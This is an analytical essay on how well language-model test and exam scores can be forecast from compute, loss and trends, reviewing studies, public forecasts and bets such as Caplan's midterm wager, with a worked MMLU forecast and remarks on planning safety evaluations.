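This method is appealing because loss keeps improving smoothly while scores are still flat. Models with the same loss also tend to get similar scores even if their sizes differ, as Du and colleagues found.

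But this only works if the average loss captures everything that matters for the test, an assumption that *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticizes as too rigid. Two models can have the same average loss even if one predicts legal text better and the other predicts code better, and their bar exam scores would probably differ. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) compared models trained with the same compute on different data and found that their scores differed on HellaSwag and on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks. The paper proposes giving some tokens more weight than others when calculating the loss.

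A small error in the loss forecast can also become a large error in the score forecast. If a score rises by 30 percentage points while the loss falls by 0.1, a loss forecast that is off by 0.02 puts the score forecast off by six points.

### Why the wrong options matter

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced a further difficulty with multiple-choice tests in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* Researchers often count an answer as correct if the model gives the right option a higher probability than any other listed option, so the score also depends on how the model divides the remaining probability among the wrong options.

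Suppose a model assigns a 40% probability to the right option on a multiple-choice question and 20% to each of the three wrong ones. It gets the mark because the right option has the highest probability. A larger model assigns 45% to the right option but 50% to one of the wrong ones, so it loses the mark. Someone who had predicted the rise from 40% to 45% exactly would still have got the score wrong.

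Schaeffer and colleagues used five families of models and 12 tests. For each question, they measured how closely the models' results followed their training compute. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, they started with the probability a model assigned to the right answer out of everything it could have written. This probability had a correlation above 0.75 with compute on about 90% of the questions. The share fell to about 40% when they counted only the probability given to the listed options, and it fell further when they scored answers as right or wrong. Using the Brier score, a smoother measure, did not restore the higher correlations.

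Larger models tended to give more probability to both the right and wrong options, probably because they had learned what a plausible answer looks like. But for any given probability of the right option, the probability of the wrong options could vary by several orders of magnitude.

These are correlations for single questions, and a total over hundreds of questions is steadier. Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the fluctuations don't simply cancel out in the total, because a small shift in probability can lose the model a whole mark or have no effect. Only tests of actual forecasts can show how much this matters for a total score.

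The analysis also applies less directly to OpenAI's exams, where the model wrote an explanation before choosing a letter. Still, GPT-3.5 often ranked the right bar exam answer second, behind a tempting wrong one. To forecast the next model's score, someone had to predict how often it would rank the right answer first on those questions.

### How a small error grows

The simplest forecast skips loss altogether and extends a straight line in log-odds. Suppose a model scores 2% on a test where guessing earns nothing, and a model with ten times the compute scores 5%. In log-odds, those scores are −3.89 and −2.94, a gain of 0.95. If each further tenfold increase adds the same amount, the log-odds three steps later are:

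−2.94 + 3 × 0.95 = −0.10

That is a score of about 47%. But a score of 2% is only a handful of right answers, and the forecast changes a lot if the first model's true score was one point higher or lower.

| First score | Second score | One step later | Two steps later | Three steps later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 22% | 59% | 88% |
| 2% | 5% | 12% | 26% | 47% |
| 3% | 5% | 8% | 13% | 21% |

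An error of one percentage point is quite likely, because that is about the standard error of a 2% score on a test with 200 questions. The second score is also uncertain, which widens the range.

The prediction also depends on the choice of curve, and two scores near zero aren't enough to tell which curve is right. In another formula, which worked well in one of the backtests below, the negative logarithm of the score shrinks by the same proportion at each step. Applied to scores of 2% and 5%, this formula predicts 26% three steps later instead of 47%.

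Forecasts are less sensitive to errors in the starting scores when those scores are higher. On the bar exam's multiple-choice questions, if the gain in log-odds from GPT-3 to ChatGPT, corrected for guessing, had repeated, GPT-4 would have scored 71%, not far below its actual 75.7%. If GPT-3's true score was three points higher or lower, the forecast would be between 65% and 79%.

This calculation relies on hindsight, because it assumes that GPT-4 was one equal step beyond ChatGPT. Outsiders didn't know how much compute GPT-4 had used. Someone who expected half a step would have forecast 60%, and someone who expected two would have forecast 89%. For an exam on which models already did better than guessing, the size of the next step was more uncertain than the shape of the curve.

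### Filling in missing scores

In a backtest, researchers test a forecasting method by hiding some existing results, predicting them from the rest and measuring the error. How impressive the outcome is depends mostly on which results they hide.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2023), in *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?*, collected 56,143 results from BIG-Bench, covering 51 models in six families. They trained a small neural network to predict each score from the model's family and size, the task, and the number of worked examples in the prompt. Its typical error on randomly withheld results was under five percentage points, and its predictions explained more than 95% of the variation in scores.

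Hiding results at random makes the problem easy, because the network may already have a model's scores on a task with one and three worked examples and only need to fill in the score for two. In a harder test, Ye and colleagues hid every result for certain model families on certain tasks, and the share of variation explained fell to 86%. Even then, the network had results for those families on other tasks.

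Larger models were harder to predict than smaller ones, which is a problem for forecasting the next generation. The network often overestimated scores, and in several cases it predicted that an ability would suddenly appear when it did not. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that they mainly predicted missing scores within the range of existing models.

A different approach is to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, took 77 public models from 21 families and condensed their scores on eight common tests into three numbers per model. These captured about 97% of the variation, and the first alone captured nearly 80%. They serve the same purpose as the single number in Ho and colleagues' capability index. For each new test, the formula is:

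log-odds of the score = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are the model's three numbers, and the other constants are specific to the test. Within a model family, each number tends to follow a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Families differ in how much capability they get from the same compute, so their scores would not follow a single curve if plotted against compute. This method can still combine models from different families.

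Ruan and colleagues normally fitted their formulas to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They included four BIG-Bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cutoff between weaker and stronger models, since many of the weaker models could already do them. Their predictions were much more accurate than predictions based on compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and tested them that September on 20 newer models. The formulas still predicted scores well, even for models as capable as Llama 3.1 405B, a large open model from Meta.

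In another test, they predicted GPT-4's results on tasks that require a series of actions, using only models weaker than GPT-3.5. But the prediction also required GPT-4's own scores on MMLU, HumanEval and other tests, which nobody outside OpenAI had before the release, so an outside forecaster could not have made it in 2022. They could check their predictions against only two held-out models on one set of tasks and only GPT-4 on the other.

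The method could help estimate how a new model would do on an expensive exam from its scores on common tests. To forecast a model that doesn't exist yet, someone would first have to predict its three numbers, which brings back the problem of compute.

### Predicting larger models from compute

Lukas Finnveden in 2020 and David Owen in 2024 both tried to extrapolate test scores from loss or measures of scale, such as compute, using straight lines and S-shaped curves. Owen combined public models from different families. Ruan and colleagues point out that those families may differ in how efficiently they used compute. They think this is also why compute was a poor predictor in their own comparison.

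More controlled experiments have given conflicting results on how well scores can be predicted. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined how scores on 46 tasks from an earlier study changed as loss fell. Only 18 of the tasks (39%) followed a smooth curve that a forecaster could extend. On the others, scores got worse, rose and fell, jumped, varied too much or showed no trend.

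The trends also depended on the details of the experiment. Scores on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, followed a clean trend in one study and an irregular one in another, which differed in several ways, including giving models fewer answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, a trend was visible in the study whose models had a wider range of losses, but not in the other, where the losses were too similar to reveal it.

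The 39% is the share of tasks with a certain kind of curve and doesn't measure how large the forecasting errors would have been. Many of the models in these studies were also small. The largest model in one of the two studies had a billion parameters, less than 1% as many as GPT-3.

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reached a more optimistic conclusion. The team, from Apple, trained models with up to 17 billion parameters by a single method and tested them on 12 common tests. They predicted scores directly from compute:

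−ln(Q) = A / C^α

Q is the score, corrected for guessing where necessary, and A and α are positive constants for each test. This formula gave 26% in the example above. The team fitted it to smaller models and used it to predict the scores of models with up to 6.7 times the compute of the largest of these. They compared it with a more flexible direct formula, whose curve can bend once, and with two versions of the two-stage method.

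| Method | Average relative error | Average error in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Direct, simple formula | 2.0% | 1.5 |
| Direct, with one bend | 2.7% | 2.0 |
| Two stages, straight line from loss to score | 6.7% | 4.4 |
| Two stages, S-shaped curve from loss to score | 6.4% | 4.7 |

The formula with a bend fitted the smaller models better than the simple formula did, but predicted the larger models slightly worse. A close fit to past results is therefore weak evidence that a forecast will be good. The two-stage method had larger errors, which Krajewski and colleagues attribute to errors in the loss forecast that grow in the second stage.

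In a separate breakdown by test, the simple formula's average relative error was higher, at 4.7%. It missed by 5.6 percentage points on the math test GSM8K but by less than one point on some science questions.

The team had good conditions for forecasting because they controlled the training of every model and dropped scores less than five percentage points above guessing, which were too noisy. That cutoff would have excluded the 2% score in the example. Lourie and colleagues, however, included tasks on which models had barely begun to improve. Both teams could be right. Scores on common tests are fairly predictable once models do clearly better than guessing, but models may not have reached that point on a given task.

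The predictions also covered only a 6.7-fold increase in compute, far less than the hundredfold increase that used to separate OpenAI's whole-number generations. Their typical error of two points doesn't imply a similar error over a full generation.

### Predicting later models

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) carried out the most extensive check on whether such curves hold over time, in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*. They used results from about 5,000 existing models and tested more than 2,000 others. Most were public models that outside developers had trained further.

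At each level of pre-training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models fall below, rather than the average score. They avoided the single best score because it can be a freak result. For example, one model with a billion parameters scored 83% on a set of hard BIG-Bench tasks, while the next-best model built on the same base scored 36%. The higher-scoring model's name contains "Benchmaxx", which suggests someone tuned it for tests.

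They fitted an S-shaped curve to models from one period and checked it on models from the next. If the curve still held, 98% of the new models would score below it. The actual share was within two percentage points of that on four of the six tests, including GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions, and MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU.

That error is the share of models on the wrong side of the curve, and it doesn't measure how far their scores were from it. If the curve were far too high, all the new models would be below it, but the error would still be only two points. Averaged over all six tests, the S-shaped curve had an error of 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute had an error of 3.6. Zhang and colleagues also checked only levels of compute found in both periods, so they tested whether the curve holds for later models but not whether it holds for larger ones.

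They estimate that a model with 10²⁴ operations of pre-training compute can reach about 42% on GPQA and 56% on MMLU-Pro with good post-training. They also fitted an S-shaped curve to GPQA Diamond results that Epoch AI had collected for leading proprietary models with known compute. The curve looked much like a more flexible one, which they took as support for using it on such models. But this similarity doesn't show that the curve can forecast scores accurately, and they gave no forecasting error for GPQA Diamond.

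Competition mathematics was an exception. On the hardest level of MATH, more new models than expected scored above the old curve. Zhang and colleagues estimated that between 2022 and 2026, the score a model with 13 billion parameters could reach rose from 3% to 94% on the hardest MATH problems, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. Some of this rise could still come from compute, because developers can train a model of the same size on more text, but a forecaster in 2022 who assumed that small models would stay bad at mathematics would have been wrong.

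### What breaks the fits between generations

New training methods are the most obvious problem for these forecasts. Zhang and colleagues found that models that had only been pre-trained scored close to the best that post-training could achieve on MMLU-Pro, but far below it in mathematics and instruction following. A forecast from pre-training compute is therefore more reliable for an exam that mostly tests knowledge, because post-training raises those scores less.

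The first reasoning models fit this pattern, since o1 gained far more over GPT-4o in competition mathematics than on MMLU. But o1 also gained a lot on GPQA Diamond, so a curve for science questions would have been unreliable too. A formula that contains only pre-training compute leaves out the reinforcement learning behind much of this improvement.

New training data can change scores even if compute stays the same. When Krajewski and colleagues trained a second set of models on general web text, without the code and mathematics they had included before, scores on programming and math tests fell to the level of guessing. Scores on eight other tests still followed the formula, but with new constants. A developer who adds a large collection of legal texts could raise bar exam scores by more than the old curve predicts.

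Using loss doesn't solve this problem, because loss depends on the text used to measure it. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text. At a given loss, one collection seemed to give better results on a conversational question-answering test when they measured loss on web text, but the other seemed better when they measured it on computer code.

The fit can also fail if a model's training data include the test questions. Zhang and colleagues checked for this by comparing scores on the 2025 AIME with scores on MATH-500, an older set of problems. Models released after the contest did slightly better on the AIME than their MATH-500 scores would predict. With 90 models, the difference was not statistically significant, but a small effect remains possible.

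Scores also depend on more than training compute, because the same model can score higher by reasoning longer or making more attempts. Forecasters can account for this if they have suitable data. Krajewski and colleagues extended their formula to predict how often at least one of several attempts at a programming problem would succeed, with an average error of about three percentage points. In an exam, though, the model also has to choose which attempt to submit.

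Ruan and colleagues predicted how much stronger models would gain on GSM8K from reasoning step by step, and from taking the most common of several answers, using only results from weaker models that had used the same techniques. Before o1, outsiders could not make the same kind of prediction for reinforcement learning on long chains of thought, because the method was new to them and they had no results from smaller models trained that way. OpenAI had an advantage because it could see o1's accuracy rising smoothly with compute. A developer that has tried a new method on a small scale can fit a new curve to the results while outsiders are still extrapolating from models trained with older methods.

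Even a scaling law for loss may need refitting when pre-training improves. Without a plot of loss against compute, outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI's old formula would have predicted the faster fall in its models' loss since early 2026.

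## How well did people forecast the exam results?

Most people who published forecasts in 2021 and 2022 underestimated how fast test scores would rise. Forecasts made around the start of 2025 came much closer, and one was clearly too high. Several of the worst misses happened because a single model appeared shortly before a question closed, so forecasters often misjudged timing as much as ability.

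### A forecast about the bar exam

In late December 2022, after GPT-3.5 got half of the bar exam's multiple-choice questions right, Bommarito and Katz wrote that it was "quite possible" that a language model would pass within 0 to 18 months. Less than three months later, on March 14, 2023, OpenAI announced that GPT-4 had passed.

The forecast was right, though GPT-4 came out early in the predicted range, which ended in mid-2024. The forecast is hard to score more exactly because "quite possible" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance.

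Besides extending a trend, Bommarito and Katz based their range on the history of similar problems and "anecdotal evidence" about GPT-4 and BLOOM, an openly available model. GPT-4 had finished training in August, so some people already knew what it could do, and rumors from them would have been better evidence than any curve fitted to older models. Katz had apparently not tried GPT-4 himself, since Molander writes in *Just the Beginning* that Katz was asked to help test it after he published the December paper.

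The same two researchers would probably have underestimated GPT-3.5, the previous model. They admitted that it had done far better than they expected, even though they had spent thousands of hours on related work over two decades.

Their test covered only the multiple-choice half of the exam. Many people then told Katz that AI would eventually pass that half but would never manage the essays. GPT-4 passed both at the same time. Molander reports that the multiple-choice result did not surprise Katz, but GPT-4's performance on the practical tasks shocked him, because candidates have to stick to the fictional law in the case file. Slightly more than half of the points GPT-4 gained over GPT-3.5 came from the written parts, so even a good forecast of the multiple-choice score would have missed much of the jump.

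### Bryan Caplan's bet

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, expected much slower progress. In January 2023 he gave ChatGPT his latest midterm in labor economics, and it scored 31 out of 100, a D. Caplan, in *AI Bet!*, argued that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and that AI was unlikely to be an exception. Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, disagreed, and they agreed on a bet:

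- By January 30, 2029, Caplan will give his six most recent midterms to an AI of Barnett's choice.
- The AI gets one attempt at each exam, and Caplan grades it as he would a student.
- Barnett wins $500 if the AI gets an A or A− on at least five of the six. Otherwise Caplan wins $500, which Barnett paid in advance.
- If Barnett thinks an exam was flawed or the grading unfair, he can appeal to the economist Alex Tabarrok, who can replace it with an earlier midterm. The bet is off if this happens to more than four exams.

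GPT-4 came out two months later, and a reader gave it the midterm that ChatGPT had nearly failed. It scored 73, according to Caplan's blog, Bet On It. An A started at 60, and only three students had done better than GPT-4. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett gave GPT-4 the exam separately, tried to grade it as strictly as Caplan would, and scored it 66. He was not yet sure that GPT-4 could win him the bet.

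Caplan wrote that he would not have been surprised by a C in 2023, a B three years later and an even mix of A's and B's by 2029. He described this timetable only after seeing the result, but it shows roughly what odds he thought he had. If the AI has a probability p of getting an A on each exam, and the six results are independent, then:

P(at least five A's) = 6p⁵(1 − p) + p⁶

With an even mix of A's and B's, p is 50% and Barnett's chance of winning is 11%. After GPT-4's result, Caplan put his own chance at 10–15%. That corresponds to a p of about 90%, so one exam had almost exactly reversed the odds. (The real results would not be independent, since one professor grades all six exams and one model writes the answers.)

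"Base rates have clearly failed me," Caplan wrote. A base rate is the share of similar past cases that turned out a certain way, and the hard part is deciding which cases are similar. Caplan had used new technologies in general. A reader of the original post objected that someone who does this will always predict failure, be right 95% of the time and miss every technology that matters. The exam scores of earlier language models were a closer comparison. Barnett pointed out that ten years earlier, an AI usually could not even answer an economics question coherently. Caplan had taken the D as a sign that the technology was bad, but on Barnett's view it showed very fast progress.

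### Whether GPT-4 had seen the midterm

Caplan first thought that GPT-4 had learned the answers from his blog, where he had published the midterm with suggested answers in January. Friends assured him that the model had no new training data. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, before the fall midterm existed, which supports their claim. But OpenAI kept adjusting the model for months afterward, so the dates alone don't quite rule out a leak.

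In April, Caplan (2023) reported in *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* that the model scored 74 out of 90, the highest mark in the class, on a midterm from a course he had never taught before. This was a better test because there were no earlier exams for GPT-4 to have memorized. In one answer, it correctly calculated that a measure that saves 800,000 years of life, but makes everyone's life 1% worse for a year, does more harm than good once the population exceeds 80 million.

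Some of the other questions were about Caplan's own published arguments, which GPT-4 could have read in training, just as his students could have for the course. Readers also complained about the grading. GPT-4 lost five points on a question about universal basic income, partly because it didn't say that the purpose of an experiment would be to convince supporters that the policy is misguided. If Caplan was marking down answers he disagreed with, a neutral grader would have given GPT-4 a higher score.

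### Where the bet stands

Caplan did not concede in 2023, and neither side seems to have announced a settlement since. He had made more than 20 public bets without losing one, according to *The Bryan Caplan Collection* (Metaculus, 2024), a set of forecasting questions. In early 2025, a prediction-market page, *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, put his chance of winning this bet at 7%. In April 2026, Caplan wrote in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that AI had developed much faster since 2017 than most people expected, but he did not mention the exams.

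Barnett has until January 2029, and he can choose the best model available by then. The law exams at the University of Maryland give a rough idea of his chances. GPT-5.5 got a grade in the A range on seven of the eight. If an AI did that well on Caplan's midterms, the formula above would give Barnett an 83% chance of winning, even without further progress.

### Forecasts of MATH and MMLU

One person's bet is weak evidence about forecasters in general. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, collected better evidence by paying forecasters on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any model would have achieved on four tests by June 30 of each of the next four years. Two of the tests, MATH and MMLU, resemble exams.

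| Test | Forecast made | Score as of | Hypermind's forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | August 2021 | June 2022 | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU | August 2021 | June 2022 | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MMLU | July 2022 | June 2023 | 72.5% | 86.4% |

All three forecasts were too low. The same forecasters overestimated image-recognition models, predicting that they would get 70.4% right on pictures altered to fool them. The best result in 2022 was 66.6%.

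Steinhardt was surprised by how high the first MATH forecasts were. The forecasters predicted a score of just over 50% for 2025, although the best model at the time of the forecast scored 6.9%. Models reached the predicted score three years early. Steinhardt had also paid Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, to predict the MATH score for 2026. They gave only about a one-in-four chance that it would exceed the score Google announced in June 2022.

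In July 2022, Steinhardt registered forecasts of the best MATH and MMLU scores for June 2023. The best MATH score was 69.6%, and he had given a 41% chance to a score that low or lower. The best MMLU score was GPT-4's 86.4%, and he had given a 66% chance to a score no higher than that. Both results were well within the range he expected. Steinhardt (2023) compared his forecasts with other people's in *AI Forecasting Two Years In*. By his own account, the crowd on Metaculus did slightly better than he did and Hypermind did worst, though that ranking rests on only two questions.

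He also checked whether the gains had come from the sources he expected. On MMLU he had expected most of the gain to come from bigger models, and it did. On MATH he estimates that GPT-4's size, its data and the balance between the two added about 11 percentage points. Another eight came from training the model on step-by-step solutions it had written itself, which OpenAI had done only to make the solutions easier for a program to read. He had not thought of that method, but he had allowed for several improvements of about that size without knowing which would happen.

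The rules of a forecasting question can affect the score as much as the choice of model. Soon after the June deadline, a version of GPT-4 that could run computer code scored 84.3% on MATH. Steinhardt's readers disagreed about whether such a score should count, because the contests that supplied the test's problems ban calculators. A forecaster who assumed the wrong rule could have been off by 15 points on that summer's MATH score.

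### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest between June and October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on subjects such as AI and nuclear weapons, as well as superforecasters, who have a proven record of accurate forecasts on many subjects. Participants exchanged arguments and could revise their forecasts. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known answers. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall.

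The superforecasters seem to have done worse on AI tests. In the first round they gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55%. The record passed that mark a year early. Steinhardt attributes this to their failure to predict the 50.3% result, which came out close to the first-round deadline. A lack of time may partly explain the miss, but he still takes it as a sign that their intuitions were off. The AI experts' final median forecast was 80%, and they gave a 5% chance to anything above 95%. OpenAI's o1 scored just under that, at 94.8%, in September 2024.

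Superforecasters also gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Google DeepMind's model reached the gold standard in July 2025. One such result would prove little by itself, but the superforecasters also underestimated AI's performance on MATH.

Steinhardt had expected AI experts to do worse than general forecasters, based on remarks he had heard in hallways. He suspects the experts did better here because they had to write down numbers and had some money at stake. They may also have learned of the 50.3% result in time to use it.

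### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Later forecasters had seen GPT-4 and the first reasoning models. In a survey by AI Digest, a website about AI progress, 421 people predicted around the start of 2025 the best scores that AI models would achieve on several tests by the end of that year. Most had worked in or studied AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results. None of the tests is an exam that people take, but FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, is fairly similar to one.

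| Test | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain in log-odds | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (computer security) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 1.1 | 2.1 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| FrontierMath | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 0.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.1 | 0.5 |

A fifth test measured skill at machine-learning research, on a scale where human experts score 1. The median forecast was 1.1 and the result was 1.13.

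These forecasts were much better than those of 2021, but in log-odds the gain on Cybench was about twice what people expected, and the gain on SWE-bench was about half what they expected. Some respondents had considered how hard Cybench was but hadn't extended its trend. Others thought developers would avoid publishing high scores on it because high scores might make their models look dangerous. Some argued that SWE-bench scores would rise quickly because scores do so once a test reaches the steep part of its curve, and because developers were training their models for SWE-bench.

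The FrontierMath forecast was easier than it looks. OpenAI's announcement of o3 in December 2024 raised the best score from 2% to 24%, so forecasters who knew about it had already seen more than half of the rise to 40.7%. Epoch AI found that people who expected human-level AI by 2030 made higher forecasts than the others but were no more accurate.

Few people seem to have published numerical forecasts of how GPT-4.5 or GPT-5 would do on exams, so claims that everyone expected too much from them are hard to check. Some simple rules would have produced forecasts that were too high. One is to expect each new GPT model to be the best in the world at release, as GPT-4 was, but GPT-4.5 scored five points lower on Epoch AI's capability index than o1, which was two months older. Another is to assume that GPT-5 would get the usual hundredfold increase in compute, which it did not.

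Early signs suggest that forecasters are underestimating progress again in 2026. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reviews its author's mid-January predictions. By early March, the forecast for the length of software tasks that models could complete half the time already looked too low. By the summer, the prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal also seemed to have failed, though this was less clear on closer inspection.

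### Size, timing or spread

The 2022 forecast for MATH was 12.7%, which was 38 points too low, but the miss was that large partly because of timing. The best score was about 7% until June 30, the day the question closed, when Google published a score of 50.3% from a model called Minerva. If Google had published it a day later, the forecast would have been too high.

Something similar happened with MMLU the next year. When GPT-4 came out, the best score from outside OpenAI was 75.2%. If the question had closed the day before, on March 13, 2023, Hypermind's July forecast of 72.5% would have been off by less than three points, but by the actual deadline it was off by 14.

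GPT-4 finished training in the same month that the Hypermind question closed. A participant in both Hypermind's forecasts and the 2022 tournament later told Steinhardt's readers that they had not forecast on the MMLU question because they knew GPT-4's result many months before the public did. The people with the best information could not use it without breaking a promise to keep it secret, so the published forecasts left it out.

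Outsiders could not have known the release date, but they could have given wider ranges to allow for this. When a new model might appear before the deadline, a sensible forecast has two peaks, one near the current record and one well above it. Hypermind's forecasters gave such narrow ranges that two of the four results in 2022 fell outside their 90% intervals. With well-chosen intervals and independent questions, that many misses would happen only about 5% of the time. The questions were not fully independent, since better language models raise scores on both MATH and MMLU, which makes two misses less surprising. But the MMLU result fell far outside the expected range again in 2023.

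The forecasters' ranges were too narrow partly because the platform's software limited how wide some of them could be. The average payout was also only about $20 per question, which gave forecasters little incentive to do much research. Samotsvety had neither problem and still expected much slower progress on MATH than occurred, so the forecasts were also too low.

Epoch AI reports the median forecasts for 2025, which can't show whether people's ranges were too narrow. Medians also hide disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describes a three-year survey in which AI experts mostly expect AI to have large effects on society by 2040 but disagree widely about how fast those effects will come.

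### What a simple trend line would have scored

Extrapolating from scores on one test can be less accurate than a forecaster's guess. On June 29, 2022, the record on MATH was 6.9% and had hardly changed for a year, so a trend line would have predicted almost no progress. The next day, the record rose to 50.3%. Another gain of that size in log-odds would have brought it to 93% by mid-2023. The actual result was 69.6%, only slightly below Steinhardt's median forecast.

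The line is more accurate on MMLU, where scores had risen more steadily. DeepMind's Gopher scored 60% in December 2021, and the record in June 2022 was 67.5%. Extending that rate in log-odds for another year gives about 79%, which is still too low, but the error is half the size of Hypermind's.

Anyone extrapolating the trend would also have predicted that GPT-4 would pass the multiple-choice half of the bar exam. Bommarito and Katz put the raw mark needed for a typical pass at about 60%, and another gain as large as the one from GPT-3 to ChatGPT would have taken GPT-4 comfortably above that. The trend could not be used to predict when the next model would come out, but the anecdotes about GPT-4 helped with that.

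Barnett had learned to take trends seriously by losing a bet himself. In *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, published in 2022, he and Besiroglu bet against people who thought that extremely dangerous AI could be three to seven years away. The bet's milestones included scores on MATH and MMLU. By that November, two months before his bet with Caplan, Barnett thought he would probably lose. He conceded two days after GPT-4's release, and Besiroglu conceded in December 2023. One of the bettors later explained that they had not thought carefully about the milestones, and that past trends had already pointed to a loss unless progress slowed a lot.

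## How should forecasts and safety plans allow for the next jump?

Forecasters should predict a model's general ability first, convert that into a score on the test they care about, and allow separately for a new training method. Developers who plan for dangerous abilities need a similar allowance, because a model can improve faster than the trend between two safety tests, as OpenAI's o1 did in 2024.

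### A worked forecast

Suppose that in early September 2024, shortly before OpenAI announced o1, someone wanted to forecast how the company's best model would score on MMLU at the end of the year. The calculation below uses Epoch AI's capability index, which did not exist then, so it shows how the method works but not how well a real forecaster would have done.

The forecaster first projects ability. According to Epoch AI, the best index score among models without reasoning training rose by 6 points a year. Extending that trend gives a score of about 134 for December 2024.

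The next task is to convert 134 into an MMLU score. Guessing gives 25%. At the other end, the newsletter Understanding AI puts the practical maximum at about 93%, because around 6.5% of the questions contain errors. This version of the log-odds allows for both limits:

ln((p − 0.25) / (0.93 − p))

| Model | Capability index | MMLU | Adjusted log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | 70.0% | 0.67 |
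| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 86.4% | 2.23 |
| GPT-4o | 128.8 | 88.0% | 2.53 |

From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, the adjusted log-odds rose by 1.86 and the index rose by 10.2 points, so the log-odds rose by about 0.18 per index point. A model with an ability of 134 on the index would be 5.2 points above GPT-4o. That adds 0.94 to GPT-4o's adjusted log-odds and gives a forecast of 90.9%.

Past errors indicate how wide the forecast's range should be. GPT-4 was three points above the line and Claude 3 Opus was nearly three below it, so a typical error is about three points. If errors follow a bell curve, the 90% range is 129 to 139 for ability and 88.2% to 92.2% for MMLU. Two errors are too few to estimate the spread well, so a careful forecaster would widen both ranges.

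Forecasts should allow separately for a new training method, because past errors in forecasting models trained the old way don't reflect its effect. Suppose the forecaster gives a 10% chance to a new method that adds another 6 to 12 points. Both the chance and the size of the gain are guesses, but leaving the method out amounts to giving it no chance at all. The index later put o1 at 142.7. Including the allowance would have raised the forecaster's probability of a score at least that high from 0.2% to about 5.5%.

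Ho and colleagues ran a similar check on their own index. A straight-line forecast from the start of September 2024 slightly underestimated the following year's models. Every model that set a record after October 2024 was a reasoning model.

The MMLU forecast of 90.9% was almost exactly right, since o1 scored 90.8%, but the ability forecast behind it was nearly nine points too low. MMLU scores were so close to the maximum that even a large error in the ability forecast hardly changed the predicted score.

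### Why the middle of the scale is hardest to forecast

The same ability forecast gives very different score ranges on other tests. The table shows four invented tests that have the same slope as MMLU but differ in difficulty. All four have no guessing and a maximum score of 100%. The last column shows the score if a new method adds nine points.

| GPT-4o's score | Low (129) | Central (134) | High (139) | New method (143) |
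|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 11% | 21% |
| 20% | 21% | 39% | 61% | 76% |
| 50% | 51% | 72% | 86% | 93% |
| 90% | 90% | 96% | 98% | 99% |
| MMLU, 88% | 88% | 91% | 92% | 93% |

The range from low to high is about 40 percentage points on the test that starts at 20%, but only eight on the test that starts at 90%. On these invented tests, one more point of ability raises the score by roughly:

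0.18 × p × (1 − p)

The same underlying improvement adds 4.5 percentage points to a score of 50%, 1.6 to a score of 90% and 0.4 to a score of 2%. Scores on GPQA Diamond were near the middle of the scale in 2024, when o1 raised the score by almost 27 points.

On safety tests, the most worrying jumps are those that start from a low score. A model that scores 20% on a test of a dangerous skill may look harmless, yet its successor could score 76%. A score of 2% is more reassuring, but it too is little help in predicting when scores will rise. Developers can get an earlier warning by adding easier versions of the same tasks, on which scores start to climb sooner.

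### When the test is saturated

A saturated test can't show whether a forecast of a model's abilities was right, and writing a harder test takes time. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (October 2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK's AI Security Institute and elsewhere, examined what can be learned from how models solve problems that they all get right. Two correct solutions can differ a good deal in quality, and transcripts record the model's reasoning, messages and tool use.

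The researchers simulated saturation with past models. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and used each group to predict the abilities of the next. A problem counted as saturated if the three best models in the earlier group all solved it. The prediction methods were given only correct solutions to those problems. The researchers then used the remaining, harder problems to measure each newer model's true ability.

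The main test covered 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026 in science, mathematics, coding and computer security. The table shows each method's average squared error, so lower is better.

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Assume the new model equals the average earlier model | 1.37 |
| Give each transcript a numerical representation of its text | 1.01 |
| Have a language model score each transcript separately | 1.01 |
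| Use simple features, such as length | 0.86 |
| Have a language model compare two transcripts at a time | 0.26 |

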